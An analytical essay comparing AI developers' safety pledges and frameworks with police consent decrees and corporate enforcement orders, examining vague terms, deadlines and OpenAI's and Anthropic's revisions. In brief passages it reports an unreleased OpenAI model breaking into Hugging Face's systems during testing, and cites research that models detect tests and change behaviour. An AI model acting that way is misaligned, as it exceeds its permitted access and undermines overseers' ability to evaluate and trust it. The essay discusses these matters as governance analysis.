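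Organisations usually promise more than they do, but with these pauses OpenAI went further than its latest written commitments. In July the Future of Life Institute had reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a red line. OpenAI then paused on its own twice in about six weeks, which was closer to what it had originally promised in Seoul. The federal government was not forcing it to stop. Lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down, but President Trump had just told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

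But the pauses don't show that OpenAI would keep a pledge that went against its interests. A model that breaks into other people's computers is a legal and commercial danger to the company that built it, so OpenAI was partly protecting itself when it stopped to fix the problem. OpenAI also decided for itself what to halt and when its safeguards were good enough to start again, whereas a police department under a decree has to leave such decisions to a judge.

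Along with the first pause, OpenAI announced that it was isolating its test environments more strictly and restricting network access and permissions across its research systems, according to eWeek. These changes may matter more than the pauses if they last, but outsiders can't easily check them.

Another recent pledge requires much less of the company. In September 2026 OpenAI pledged to "advocate for" international approaches to deciding when AI development should slow or stop, a promise it could keep by giving speeches.

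## Do findings about police and prisons apply to AI companies?

Some of these findings apply to AI companies. Companies under court and agency orders also adopt policies without putting them into practice, so there is little reason to expect AI companies to be different. The figures on how long reform takes are much less applicable, because police departments are often slow for reasons that hardly affect AI developers, such as lack of money and union contracts. Unlike police departments, AI companies are also under competitive pressure to break their promises, because slowing down helps their rivals.

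### Reasons to expect AI companies to do better

Detroit's police could blame a lack of money for unfinished reforms, but a leading AI developer that skips a promised test can't. Its managers also control the work more closely. A police chief can't watch what hundreds of officers do alone on the street, whereas relatively few people at an AI company decide on a release, and the chief executive can stop it. Pledges about releases should therefore be easier to keep than rules about the use of force, if the chief executive wants to keep them. When a company breaks such a pledge, its top executives probably made that decision.

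The Justice Department also picked its police departments because they were in trouble. Federal investigators, though usually not courts, had found that these departments broke the law. Nobody had made a comparable finding against the companies that signed the White House and Seoul commitments. These companies may therefore do better than the departments Chanin studied, just as a random sample of police departments probably would. But the lack of a finding also leaves AI companies' safety testing without a baseline for measuring progress. Seattle had one because investigators estimated, before its decree, how often its officers used force unconstitutionally.

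AI companies also write many of their own terms, which makes the terms easier to keep. But this lets a company close its implementation gap by promising less, which a police department can't do without a judge's consent.

### Reasons to expect them to do worse

A police department has no competitors, so Cleveland's officers can spend a month in training without a rival force replacing them. According to Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which all of them would be better off if everyone were careful, but each can gain by cutting corners.

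Suppose two developers each gain 3 if both keep a pledge and 2 if both break it. If only one breaks it, that developer gains 4 and the other gains 1. Each developer gains 1 more by breaking the pledge, whatever the other does, so both break it and get 2 instead of 3. A penalty changes this if its size multiplied by the chance of getting caught is more than 1.

Those numbers are only an illustration, and the dilemma is not always so strict. A company whose model breaks into other people's computers suffers for it, which is partly why OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. Competitive pressure should be greatest on safeguards that take time and that customers never see. Competition can also weaken pledges unrelated to testing. After staff protests in 2018, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Wildeford reports that it dropped the promise in early 2025, citing competition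 and a complicated geopolitical situation. Those reasons may have been an excuse, but a police chief could not give them.

AI products also change much faster than police work. Seattle's monitor submitted a new use-of-force policy sixteen months after the settlement, when officers were still doing much the same job. An AI developer may replace a model within weeks of testing it, and could go through several generations of models in the two years of sustained compliance usually required of police. A developer can change its safeguards just as quickly, so a willing AI company probably needs less time than police departments take to complete reforms. But more can go wrong at an AI company during a delay of the same length.

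Inspectors of AI companies may also have more trouble than police monitors in understanding what they inspect. A police monitor can read a force report and judge whether the officer's account makes sense. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent AI models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour, and that access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve this. Rost compared six ways of governing AI and found that disclosure helps less as systems become more capable relative to their overseers. But a single analyst made all the ratings, and the most capable systems also had the weakest rules, so the comparison can't separate the effect of capability from that of weak rules.

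Police cases usually start with someone getting hurt. Seattle's began with the killing of John T. Williams, and 119 people joined the suit in Oakland. If an AI company skips a test and no one is harmed, there may be nobody with a loss to sue over. This matters less where a public official can sue, as the US Attorney General can in police cases.

### Facebook, Twitter and Boeing

Companies under government orders are a closer match for AI developers than police departments are. Like AI developers, they have competitors, money and managers who control the work. Two of the best-known orders concern software companies, and both came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that handles deceptive business practices and shares responsibility for mergers with the Justice Department.

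A 2012 FTC order barred Facebook from misrepresenting how much personal information it shared with outsiders, and required it to run a reasonable privacy programme. At the time, an app could collect data about a user's friends as well as the user. In May 2012, while the order was pending, Facebook added a notice about this to its main privacy page. According to the FTC (2019), Facebook removed the notice four months after the order became final, although the sharing continued. In 2014 Facebook announced that it would stop letting apps collect friends' data, but the FTC alleged that it did not fully stop until at least June 2018. The FTC also alleged that whether Facebook enforced its rules against app developers often depended on whether it was making money from them.

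The matter became a scandal in March 2018, when journalists reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of users. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a new 20-year order. The order required Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to certify compliance every quarter, with personal penalties for a false certificate. It also required the company to review the privacy risks of every new product before launch.

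In 2023 the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of continuing to break its obligations. The two sides were still arguing in November 2026 about who had authority over the settlement. Meta told a federal judge that the court did and the FTC did not, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. In a separate case about deceiving users, which did not depend on the FTC's order, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had wilfully lied on 26 occasions, including about its investigation of app developers after the Cambridge Analytica scandal (Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*). In October 2026 a judge there ordered Meta to pay the state $25 billion, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026).

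A 2011 order barred Twitter from misrepresenting how it protected users' private information. From May 2013 to September 2019, the company asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, but also used them to target advertisements (Justice Department's *Twitter Agrees with DOJ and FTC to Pay $150 Million Civil Penalty*). More than 140 million people had provided them, according to the FTC. Twitter itself disclosed the practice in October 2019 and called it unintentional. In May 2022 it agreed to pay $150 million and accept a stricter order.

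The company, now called X, disputes how serious this was. X Corp.'s *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside or, in the Alternative, Modify Decision* (2026) points out that two California courts rejected a private suit over the same conduct because Twitter's privacy policy told users that it might use their contact details for marketing. California's Supreme Court has since agreed to review that case, but only to decide who may sue. The Facebook and Twitter cases both ended in settlements, so no trial tested the FTC's allegations. Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2026), an advocacy group that supports X's petition, argues that companies often sign such orders to avoid bad publicity and a long lawsuit, even if they did nothing wrong.

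**Boeing.** Two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In January 2021 the company signed a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file a criminal charge but agree to drop it if the company keeps certain promises for a set time. Boeing admitted conspiring to defraud the United States and promised to build a compliance programme to prevent and detect fraud throughout its operations. In May 2024 the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had failed to design, implement and enforce that programme (Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*). A panel had blown off a 737 Max in flight four months earlier, but the breach concerned the compliance programme, not that accident.

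Boeing then agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December 2024, partly because it would have let Boeing veto the government's choice of independent monitor, according to The Texas Lawbook. In May 2025, under a new administration, the Justice Department agreed to drop the charge. Boeing was to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures, Fortune (2025) reported. It could choose its own compliance consultant instead of having to accept an independent monitor.

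Judge O'Connor thought the new agreement failed to secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe, but he dismissed the criminal case against Boeing in November 2025 because he had no power to refuse, according to FlightGlobal. The government argued that Boeing had improved and that aviation regulators were watching it more closely (The Standard's *US judge approves Trump administration's decision to drop Boeing criminal case*). Relatives of the dead, whom a court had formally recognised as crime victims in 2022, appealed and lost in March 2026. The appeals court held that they could no longer challenge the 2021 agreement because Boeing's breach had ended it. Having identifiable victims is not enough to get an agreement enforced.

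| | From the start of the breach to its exposure | Who exposed it | From exposure to a settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Facebook** | About 5 years 3 months | Journalists | 16 months |
| **Twitter** | About 6 years 5 months | Twitter | 2 years 7 months |
| **Boeing** | Up to 3 years 4 months | The Justice Department | 12 months |

The two privacy breaches lasted for years even though both orders required outside assessments of the company. Both companies had the means to comply. Facebook only had to leave a notice on a web page, and Twitter had to keep two uses of the same data separate or tell users about both. By the tests for inability and unwillingness, Facebook looks unwilling. Twitter is harder to classify. It blamed engineering mistakes and reported the problem itself, but the practice also helped its main source of income.

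Boeing's case is closer to paper compliance in a police department, because Boeing had promised a working programme throughout the company and prosecutors concluded that it had not put one into practice. The corporate cases support applying the police findings about practice to AI companies. They also suggest that a breach can go unnoticed outside the company for many generations of AI models.

### Orders that the government gives up

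When Seattle and the Justice Department both wanted to replace the police decree in 2023, Judge Robart could refuse. The public has less of this protection when the order is against a company. Judge O'Connor could not stop the Justice Department from dropping the Boeing case, and the FTC can cancel its own administrative orders.

The US government has begun to reconsider its orders against AI companies. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the FTC to review all its orders and seek to change or cancel any that unduly burden AI innovation, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order Pursuant to White House AI Action*. That December, the FTC cancelled a year-old order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. The FTC also concluded that the facts in its original complaint did not show that Rytr had broken the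 law, so it was not simply excusing a known offender.

X's petition is a more important test. In May 2026, X asked the FTC to cancel the 2022 order or let it expire by the end of the year. X argued that the people responsible had left, that an outside assessor had found no material breach of the new order, and that the paperwork, which had cost nearly $17 million, was diverting engineers from innovation. X also invoked American leadership in AI, because it belongs to the same corporate family as the AI developer xAI. A letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026) replied that granting the petition would let any company escape oversight by changing its name. If X succeeds, other large technology companies would probably ask for the same, according to *X petition could drive changes to 20-year US FTC consent orders* (Swift, 2026).

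The FTC is also less independent than when it made these orders. Law360's *The End Of An 'Independent' FTC* reports that the Supreme Court ended FTC commissioners' protection from presidential control in June 2026. An AI company facing a long federal order may now reasonably hope to outlast the administration that imposed it. Police departments can hope for the same, since the Justice Department abandoned several of its cases in 2025, but a decree that a judge has already signed is harder to end.

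### What merger decrees add

The Facebook, Twitter and Boeing cases are well known because the agreements went wrong, so they can't show how often companies keep such agreements. One deferred prosecution agreement also can't show how often companies reoffend after signing one. Merger decrees offer somewhat broader evidence. When a merger would harm competition, the FTC or the Justice Department may let it go ahead if the companies sign a decree, usually promising to sell part of the business to a competitor.

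Gelfand and Ewing (2013), in *Be careful what you wish for*, found only a handful of recent cases in which the government had taken formal action over a broken merger decree. This count can't be read as a compliance rate, because investigations are confidential and companies that file a report late or miss a deadline for a sale rarely end up in court. Gelfand and Ewing were also lawyers at a firm that advises merging companies. But they report that agencies infrequently appointed a trustee, which they can do when a company fails to sell a business in time, to sell it at whatever price it will fetch. Most of the required sales therefore probably went through.

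None of the five enforcement cases they describe arose simply because a company failed to sell a business on time. Two hospitals negotiated jointly with insurers after promising not to. Boston Scientific, which makes medical devices, withheld technology that it had to license to a competitor. AT&T allegedly used confidential information from businesses it was selling to win over their customers. Exelon, an electricity company, bid too high in a power market. Two oilfield companies combined businesses that a decree required them to keep separate.

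A company sells a business only once, and the buyer will complain if it doesn't get what it paid for. A continuing duty is easier to break because the company has to meet it every day, mostly where outsiders can't see. AI pledges similarly combine a single visible step, publishing a safety framework, with a continuing duty to follow it. A good record of publishing frameworks is therefore weak evidence that companies will follow them.

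### Would penalties discourage companies from making pledges?

Wildeford's defence of voluntary pledges is also a good argument against comparing AI companies with police. A police department under a decree has usually broken rules that everyone already understood, whereas AI companies are trying out safeguards for dangers that nobody has dealt with before, and some of those safeguards will prove useless. A government that writes detailed rules too early may lock in the wrong ones. It can learn more by letting companies experiment and then turning what works into law. Wildeford cites aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices voluntarily and regulators later made many of them compulsory. Pledges can also acquire legal force without new legislation, because courts often judge whether a company was careless by what others in its industry do.

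On this view, punishing companies for broken pledges would backfire, because it would penalize a company that promised a difficult test and failed to complete it, but not a competitor that had promised nothing. This would encourage companies to promise nothing, or to make pledges too vague to break.

Penalties may also discourage companies from admitting a breach. Twitter and Exelon were both penalized despite admitting theirs. Exelon reported its violation almost immediately, and the Justice Department did not dispute that it was accidental, but the company still paid $400,000. That payment only took back its extra profit and covered the cost of the investigation, so it probably discouraged admissions only slightly.

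But penalties discourage pledges only if a company loses little by refusing to make one. Merging companies keep signing decrees, despite the fines for breaking them, because the government may otherwise go to court to block the merger. The judge who fined Boston Scientific about $7 million warned that without strong enforcement, companies would sign decrees to get the government to drop its case and then break them. AI companies that make voluntary pledges to head off regulation could do the same. A law such as SB 53 removes the option of making no pledge by requiring every large developer to have a framework, though a developer can still promise very little in it.

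People learn from an experiment only if someone reports the result. The comparison with experiments is therefore a good reason to be lenient with a company that tries a new safeguard and announces that it failed, but not with one that drops the safeguard quietly. The comparison also doesn't excuse leaving a notice on Facebook's privacy page, which was not an experiment.

Critics of voluntary pledges can overstate their case too. In *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI*, Griffin (2023) wrote that companies were highly likely to break the White House commitments because they faced no regulator or penalty. Griffin, who works for the browser maker Mozilla, cited decades of experience with technology companies but named no specific broken promise. The results so far are more mixed. Wang and colleagues found public evidence for about half of what the companies had promised,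 and some companies have delayed releases when nothing forced them to.

Wildeford does not expect the experimental stage to last, and wants governments to be ready with binding rules. Aviation had decades to develop its safety standards and could learn from each crash. AI is developing much faster, and Wildeford warns that its worst accidents may leave no chance to try again.

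## How should terms and deadlines be written, and who may change them?

An American judge can hold someone in contempt only for breaking an order that was clear. Federal court rules require an injunction to state its terms specifically and to describe in reasonable detail what it requires or forbids. In *International Longshoremen's Association v. Philadelphia Marine Trade Association* (1967), the Supreme Court reversed a contempt ruling against a dockworkers' union because the judge had ordered the union to comply with an arbitrator's award without explaining what it had to do. The Court confirmed in *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019) that a court should not use civil contempt where there is a "fair ground of doubt" about whether the conduct was wrong.

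The rule stops judges from punishing people who guessed wrong about what an order meant. It also means that any ambiguity in the order favors whoever has to comply. A police department that takes eight months to close complaints can argue that it obeyed a decree to close them "promptly", but not a decree to close them within 90 days. Chicago's decree used the word "timely" in its terms on crisis intervention, and the city settled on a working definition only in late 2025, more than six years after the decree took effect.

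Clear terms may help even when nobody goes to court. Chanin cites earlier research in which clear goals and specific priorities tended to occur alongside faithful implementation. But a clear term can require very little. Seattle's duties on bias-free policing were easy to check because they mostly concerned a policy and training, and the city met them while large racial disparities remained.

### Rewriting a vague promise

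OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 and designated it as the company's framework under SB 53, so California could sue over a breach. But the state would first have to identify a breach, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as violating a framework under that law.

The part on safeguards begins, "OpenAI implements appropriate safety mitigations to address the systemic risks stemming from our models". It would be hard to prove that OpenAI had breached this sentence, because it doesn't define "appropriate". A later sentence makes the firmer commitment that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels. But OpenAI also decides whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, using what it calls a "holistic judgment".

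An enforceable version would name an actor, an act, a trigger, a date and a proof. The following rewrite uses OpenAI's own risk tiers, with other details chosen for illustration:

> When OpenAI places a model in Tier 2 or above for cyber offence, the Head of Preparedness will hire an outside team to spend ten working days trying to get around the model's safeguards. The team will finish within 30 days and before anyone outside OpenAI can use the model. If the team gets the model to carry out any attack from a list agreed beforehand, OpenAI will not release the model until its safeguards withstand a second test. OpenAI will publish the team's signed report on the day it releases the model.

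Tier 2 covers models that, for example, can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

| | Original sentence | Rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor** | OpenAI | The Head of Preparedness |
| **Act** | "Appropriate" mitigations | Hire a team to attack the safeguards, and hold the model back if the attack succeeds |
| **Trigger** | Systemic risks | The model enters Tier 2 for cyber offence |
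| **Date** | None | Within 30 days, and before release |
| **Proof** | None | The outside team's signed report |

OpenAI can write precise terms when it wants to. Although the sentence about safeguards is vague, the same framework includes precise terms about documents. OpenAI promises to consider every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models, and to publish its reasons for any material change to the framework within 30 days.

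The company has also been precise about one safeguard, though in a blog post. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), automated monitors send the highest-priority alert when a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. The safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and if they can't, they are "expected to pause the activity". This rule specifies an actor, an act, a trigger and a time limit. It lacks only a firmer verb than "expected" and a published record of alerts and pauses that would let outsiders check it.

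An exact term can make a promise look stronger than it is if nobody knows how to meet it. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold safety buffer in its tests, a margin between the models it had tested and larger ones that might be dangerous. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not confidently predict one.

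Fixing the test in advance can also backfire. The 2024 revision replaced prespecified tests with a requirement that Anthropic make a positive case that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold. Anthropic explained that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. This is a good reason not to write a particular test into a five-year promise, but a weaker reason for choosing the test after seeing the results. A company could still update its tests if it deposited each new one and its pass mark with an outside body before running it.

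The rewritten promise has the same weakness, since OpenAI would still decide when a model had entered Tier 2. An outside body could make that decision instead, or the promise could treat a model as Tier 2 unless OpenAI showed otherwise. OpenAI says it has already done something similar, treating models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out.

### What happens when a deadline passes

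The police settlements that Chanin studied set many exact dates. Most deadlines for individual components fell between three and 25 months after the start. Departments missed them by months or years without penalty, and seem to have ignored some altogether. Chanin calls the deadlines "purely aspirational" and thinks they were too short to be very useful for motivating departments or measuring progress.

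Final deadlines had more effect, probably because departments that had complied by then could get rid of their monitors, while those that had failed to comply faced more oversight. The approaching deadline sped up the police department's work in Washington, but in Prince George's County it seems to have hurried the monitor instead.

A final deadline therefore puts pressure on whoever can end the case, who may be the inspector. Continuing oversight automatically until the organisation proves it has complied can reduce this pressure. The inspector then doesn't have to ask for an extension and has no reason to pass an organisation because time is running out.

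Leaving out a deadline has worked badly. In its second *Brown* decision, in 1955, the Supreme Court told school districts to desegregate "with all deliberate speed". Nearly a decade later, only about 1% of Black children in the eleven states of the former Confederacy attended school with white children. Most Black children there did so by the early 1970s, after Congress had let the government withhold money from segregated schools and the Supreme Court had demanded plans that would work "now". The lack of a deadline was only one cause of the delay, because many officials openly resisted desegregation and would probably have missed any deadline.

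Deadlines set by legislators don't guarantee action either. In *The Tragedy of Distrust in the Implementation of Federal Environmental Law* (1991), the legal scholar Richard Lazarus cites a finding that the US Environmental Protection Agency had met only about 14% of the deadlines set by Congress. He argues that unrealistic demands fed a cycle in which the agency failed, Congress trusted it less, and Congress then imposed stricter demands.

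Anthropic took a much smaller lapse more seriously than the police monitors took theirs. Its first policy required tests for dangerous capabilities every three months. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished the latest round three days late, and extended the interval to six months. It said the shorter interval had made its teams put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones. That is plausible, but an organisation that simply wanted more time would say the same. Chanin's record favours the longer interval if the company keeps to it, since people soon learn to ignore deadlines that nobody can meet.

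A deadline works best when missing it has an automatic consequence. If a company must test a model before release, for example, it can't sell the model until it has done the test. But missing a 1 June deadline to publish a report has no consequence unless someone is ready to enforce it.

### Dates, events and the speed of AI

Deadlines tied to an event also keep up with the technology better than calendar dates do. If a company tests its models every January and releases a much stronger one in March, that model could be in use for ten months before its first test. A rule that requires a test before every release prevents this.

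But a deadline of "before release" can be too late. In 2026, during testing, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A promise about releases would not have covered the break-in. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring during training and tests that involve tools for every model above a certain level of capability, whether or not it plans to release the model.

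Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the version that took effect in July, combines several kinds of deadline.

| Kind of deadline | Anthropic's promise | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Calendar** | Publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months | A much stronger model appears between reports |
| **Event** | Publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model | Anthropic decides what is "significantly" more capable |
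| **Event, then a time limit** | Publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks | The 30 days don't start until Anthropic makes that determination |

Combining the three kinds of deadline makes sense because each covers some of the others' gaps, though all three still leave important judgements to Anthropic. A calendar date is the hardest to dispute, so it makes a good backstop even when an event is the main trigger.

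METR reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that the length of tasks AI models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and counts a model as able to complete a task if it succeeds half the time. If the trend continues, task length will grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) in the *t* months before a deadline.

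Pittsburgh took 29 months to get its early-warning system into compliance, the fastest of the five departments Chanin studied. METR found that the best public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours. If that length kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow roughly 270-fold in 29 months, to about 7,200 hours, or three and a half years of full-time work.

| Time | Example | Doublings | Growth in task length |
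|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | OpenAI's limit for explaining a change to its framework | 0.3 | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | Anthropic's shortest interval between risk reports | 0.8 | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | Anthropic's longest interval between risk reports | 1.7 | 3.2 times |
| 16 months | Seattle's new use-of-force policy | 4.4 | 22 times |
| 24 months | Sustained compliance usually required of police | 6.7 | 100 times |
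| 29 months | Pittsburgh's early-warning system | 8.1 | 270 times |

These figures are extrapolated, and the longer ones are very uncertain. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and a model that can work 270 times longer is not necessarily 270 times more dangerous. Safety work may also get faster as models improve. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If so, an AI company could complete in weeks what takes a police department years.

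Anthropic's longest interval between risk reports is six months, enough time for task length to triple at the current pace. If progress sped up so that task length doubled every 1.8 months, it would grow tenfold in that time. A company can allow for this by tying the deadline to progress. Anthropic's 2024 policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, or after six months of improvements to a trained model. Outsiders can't easily see when a company has reached either point, so they would still need a calendar date to check against.

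### How judges change a decree

Some terms will turn out to be mistakes, and a good promise needs a way to correct them. Under a decree, a party that wants a change has to persuade a judge.

The main test for changing a consent decree comes from *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992). A decree had required a new jail in Boston with one inmate in each cell. The number of inmates then grew faster than expected, and the sheriff asked to put two men in some cells. The trial judge refused, but the Supreme Court held that he had applied too strict a standard. A party can get a decree changed if it shows that the facts or the law have changed significantly and that its proposal is suitably tailored to that change. New facts may be enough if they make compliance much more burdensome, create unforeseen obstacles that make the decree unworkable, or make enforcement harmful to the public. A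 party ordinarily can't rely on events it anticipated when it agreed to the terms.

*Horne v. Flores* (2009) made it easier for governments to be released from old court orders. A federal court had found that Arizona was not adequately funding lessons for pupils learning English. State officials later asked for relief, arguing that they had improved the teaching in other ways. The lower courts refused, but the Supreme Court ruled five to four that those courts had focused too much on money and should also have asked whether Arizona was now obeying the law by other means. The majority also worried that long-running orders can bind new officials to their predecessors' policies.

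A judge who follows these cases can be flexible, but the party seeking relief has to bring evidence, and the other side can contest it. Even when both sides agree, the judge may refuse, as Robart did in Seattle.

AI companies approve changes to their own frameworks. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to its Frontier Governance Framework, and the company presents material ones "for oversight" to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary. OpenAI can publish its reasons up to 30 days after a change, and in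 principle it could release a model under new terms before the public had seen them.

### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy seven times between March 2025 and July 2026, and recorded each change in a public log.

| Version | Main changes | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| **2.1**, March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes; dropped a promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels |
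| **2.2**, May 2025 | Excluded all sophisticated insiders from the thieves that its "ASL-3" security standard must stop | Few employees could steal a model, and theft is not the likeliest route to misuse |
| **3.0**, February 2026 | Replaced its main promise to hold models back with goals, risk reports and conditional promises | One developer can't keep the overall risk low by itself |
| **3.1**, April 2026 | Clarified the threshold for AI that automates AI research, and its own freedom to pause | Readers had found the wording unclear |
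| **3.2**, April 2026 | Let the Trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers | None given |
| **3.3**, May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | To track the threat better |
| **3.4**, July 2026 | Revised the automated-research threshold again; limited who must see unredacted risk reports; required public notice of redactions | The threshold was hard to define, and some information was too sensitive for a growing staff |

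The log is much better than no record, but it doesn't always show whether a change made a threshold stricter or looser. "To track the threat better" could describe either. For version 2.1, the update page on Anthropic's website mentions a new general promise to reconsider its thresholds, but not the promise it replaced. Readers had to find the old promise in the changelog inside the policy.

Version 3.0 was by far the largest change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarised the original commitment as not training or deploying models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and states that the company "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

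Anthropic argues that what matters to society is the total risk from all developers. It says that if a careful company stopped while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) also said, when it announced the rewrite, that it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years.

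Anthropic keeps part of the old promise, but with conditions. If it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that case and it can't yet match them. But it admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition applies. The policy requires no delay in the more likely situation, where several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless.

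Anthropic kept its earlier promise to have an outsider check about once a year whether it followed its main procedures. It must now also publish the risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The Roadmap sets public goals, which Anthropic calls "not hard commitments", though it says it will try not to lower them just because it failed to reach them. By April 2026 it had met two of these goals. One was to launch ambitious security research projects, and Anthropic replaced it with more detailed goals for those projects. That was an improvement, since a company can launch a project without getting anything useful from it.

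### OpenAI's revisions

OpenAI made its biggest published revision of the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised a sharper focus on the most important risks and stronger requirements for reducing them.

The 2023 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rated models after their safeguards were in place, whereas the "High" threshold in the new version describes what a model can do before OpenAI adds safeguards. A model could therefore be "high" under the new system and "medium" under the old one without being any more dangerous. Fortune (2025) made the change look larger than it was by reporting that OpenAI had previously refused to release any model above "medium risk", but would now release "high risk" models with suitable safeguards.

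Another change more clearly loosened the terms. Fortune reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a competitor had already released a similar one. This resembles Anthropic's later argument that one company's restraint achieves little if others go ahead. Stelling and colleagues warn that when several companies measure risk against their competitors, their standards could fall together. This could happen even if each company is only a little less careful than the last.

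OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk. It argued that persuasion did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm, and that the company could handle it through its terms of service and by monitoring use. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. The old version's highest persuasion threshold described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, which would surely be a severe harm.

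A year later the subject returned in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which covers "harmful manipulation", including campaigns to influence elections. The framework covers it because OpenAI wrote the document to satisfy European and Californian rules, and the EU's code of practice includes manipulation among the risks that developers must assess. OpenAI still calls its approach "exploratory" and sets no clear risk tiers. Even so, a company can't permanently drop a subject from its own policy if it has to follow a law or code that requires the policy to cover it.

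The blog ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, judged the 2025 revision clearly better than the old version, partly because it gave much more attention to models that pursue unintended goals during internal use. But the blog argued that OpenAI had not said how sure it needed to be that its safeguards worked, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

OpenAI now has two frameworks. It published the second in May 2026 and designated it for SB 53, but said that the first, the Preparedness Framework, remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic also says that it handles the law's requirements in separate documents. This separation is practical because laws define risks differently from the companies. But it may leave the most ambitious promises in the documents that are easiest to change and hardest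 to enforce.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its safety rules again. The announcement followed the Hugging Face breach and the company's finding that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the critical threshold for cyber capability, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI said it needed an approach that covered all of training as well as deployment. That September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their case for safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this. By November it had introduced such safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

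### Learning or retreat?

Companies nearly always describe a revision as learning, and OpenAI's changes in August 2026 fit that description. An incident exposed a specific failure, the company admitted it, and the new rule on monitoring addresses it. The rule also burdens OpenAI, because monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

Anthropic's change in version 2.2 is more doubtful. The company's reasons for excluding sophisticated insiders may be sound, but it cited no new event or test result, and it made the change only eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under the ASL-3 standard. When a company loosens a term just before having to meet it, outsiders can reasonably ask whether it would have made the same change a year earlier.

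The automated-research threshold lies somewhere in between. Anthropic first said the threshold would be crossed if AI compressed two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the speed of progress or doubling researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic chose the first. In July it added that the threshold would not be crossed if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down enough to keep overall progress level. The threshold is hard to define, and Anthropic explained its reasoning in detail. But both clarifications favoured the reading that makes the threshold harder to reach, and reaching it would require Anthropic to take extra steps, including outside review of heavily redacted risk reports.

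Version 3.0 would probably have failed the *Rufo* test. Anthropic says the situation it fears, in which it pauses and less careful developers go ahead, "has not yet arisen". Competition among AI developers was also easy to foresee in 2023. Anthropic's best argument would have been that enforcing the old promise could harm the public, but a judge would probably have told it to come back when that was about to happen and propose a change that addressed only that harm.

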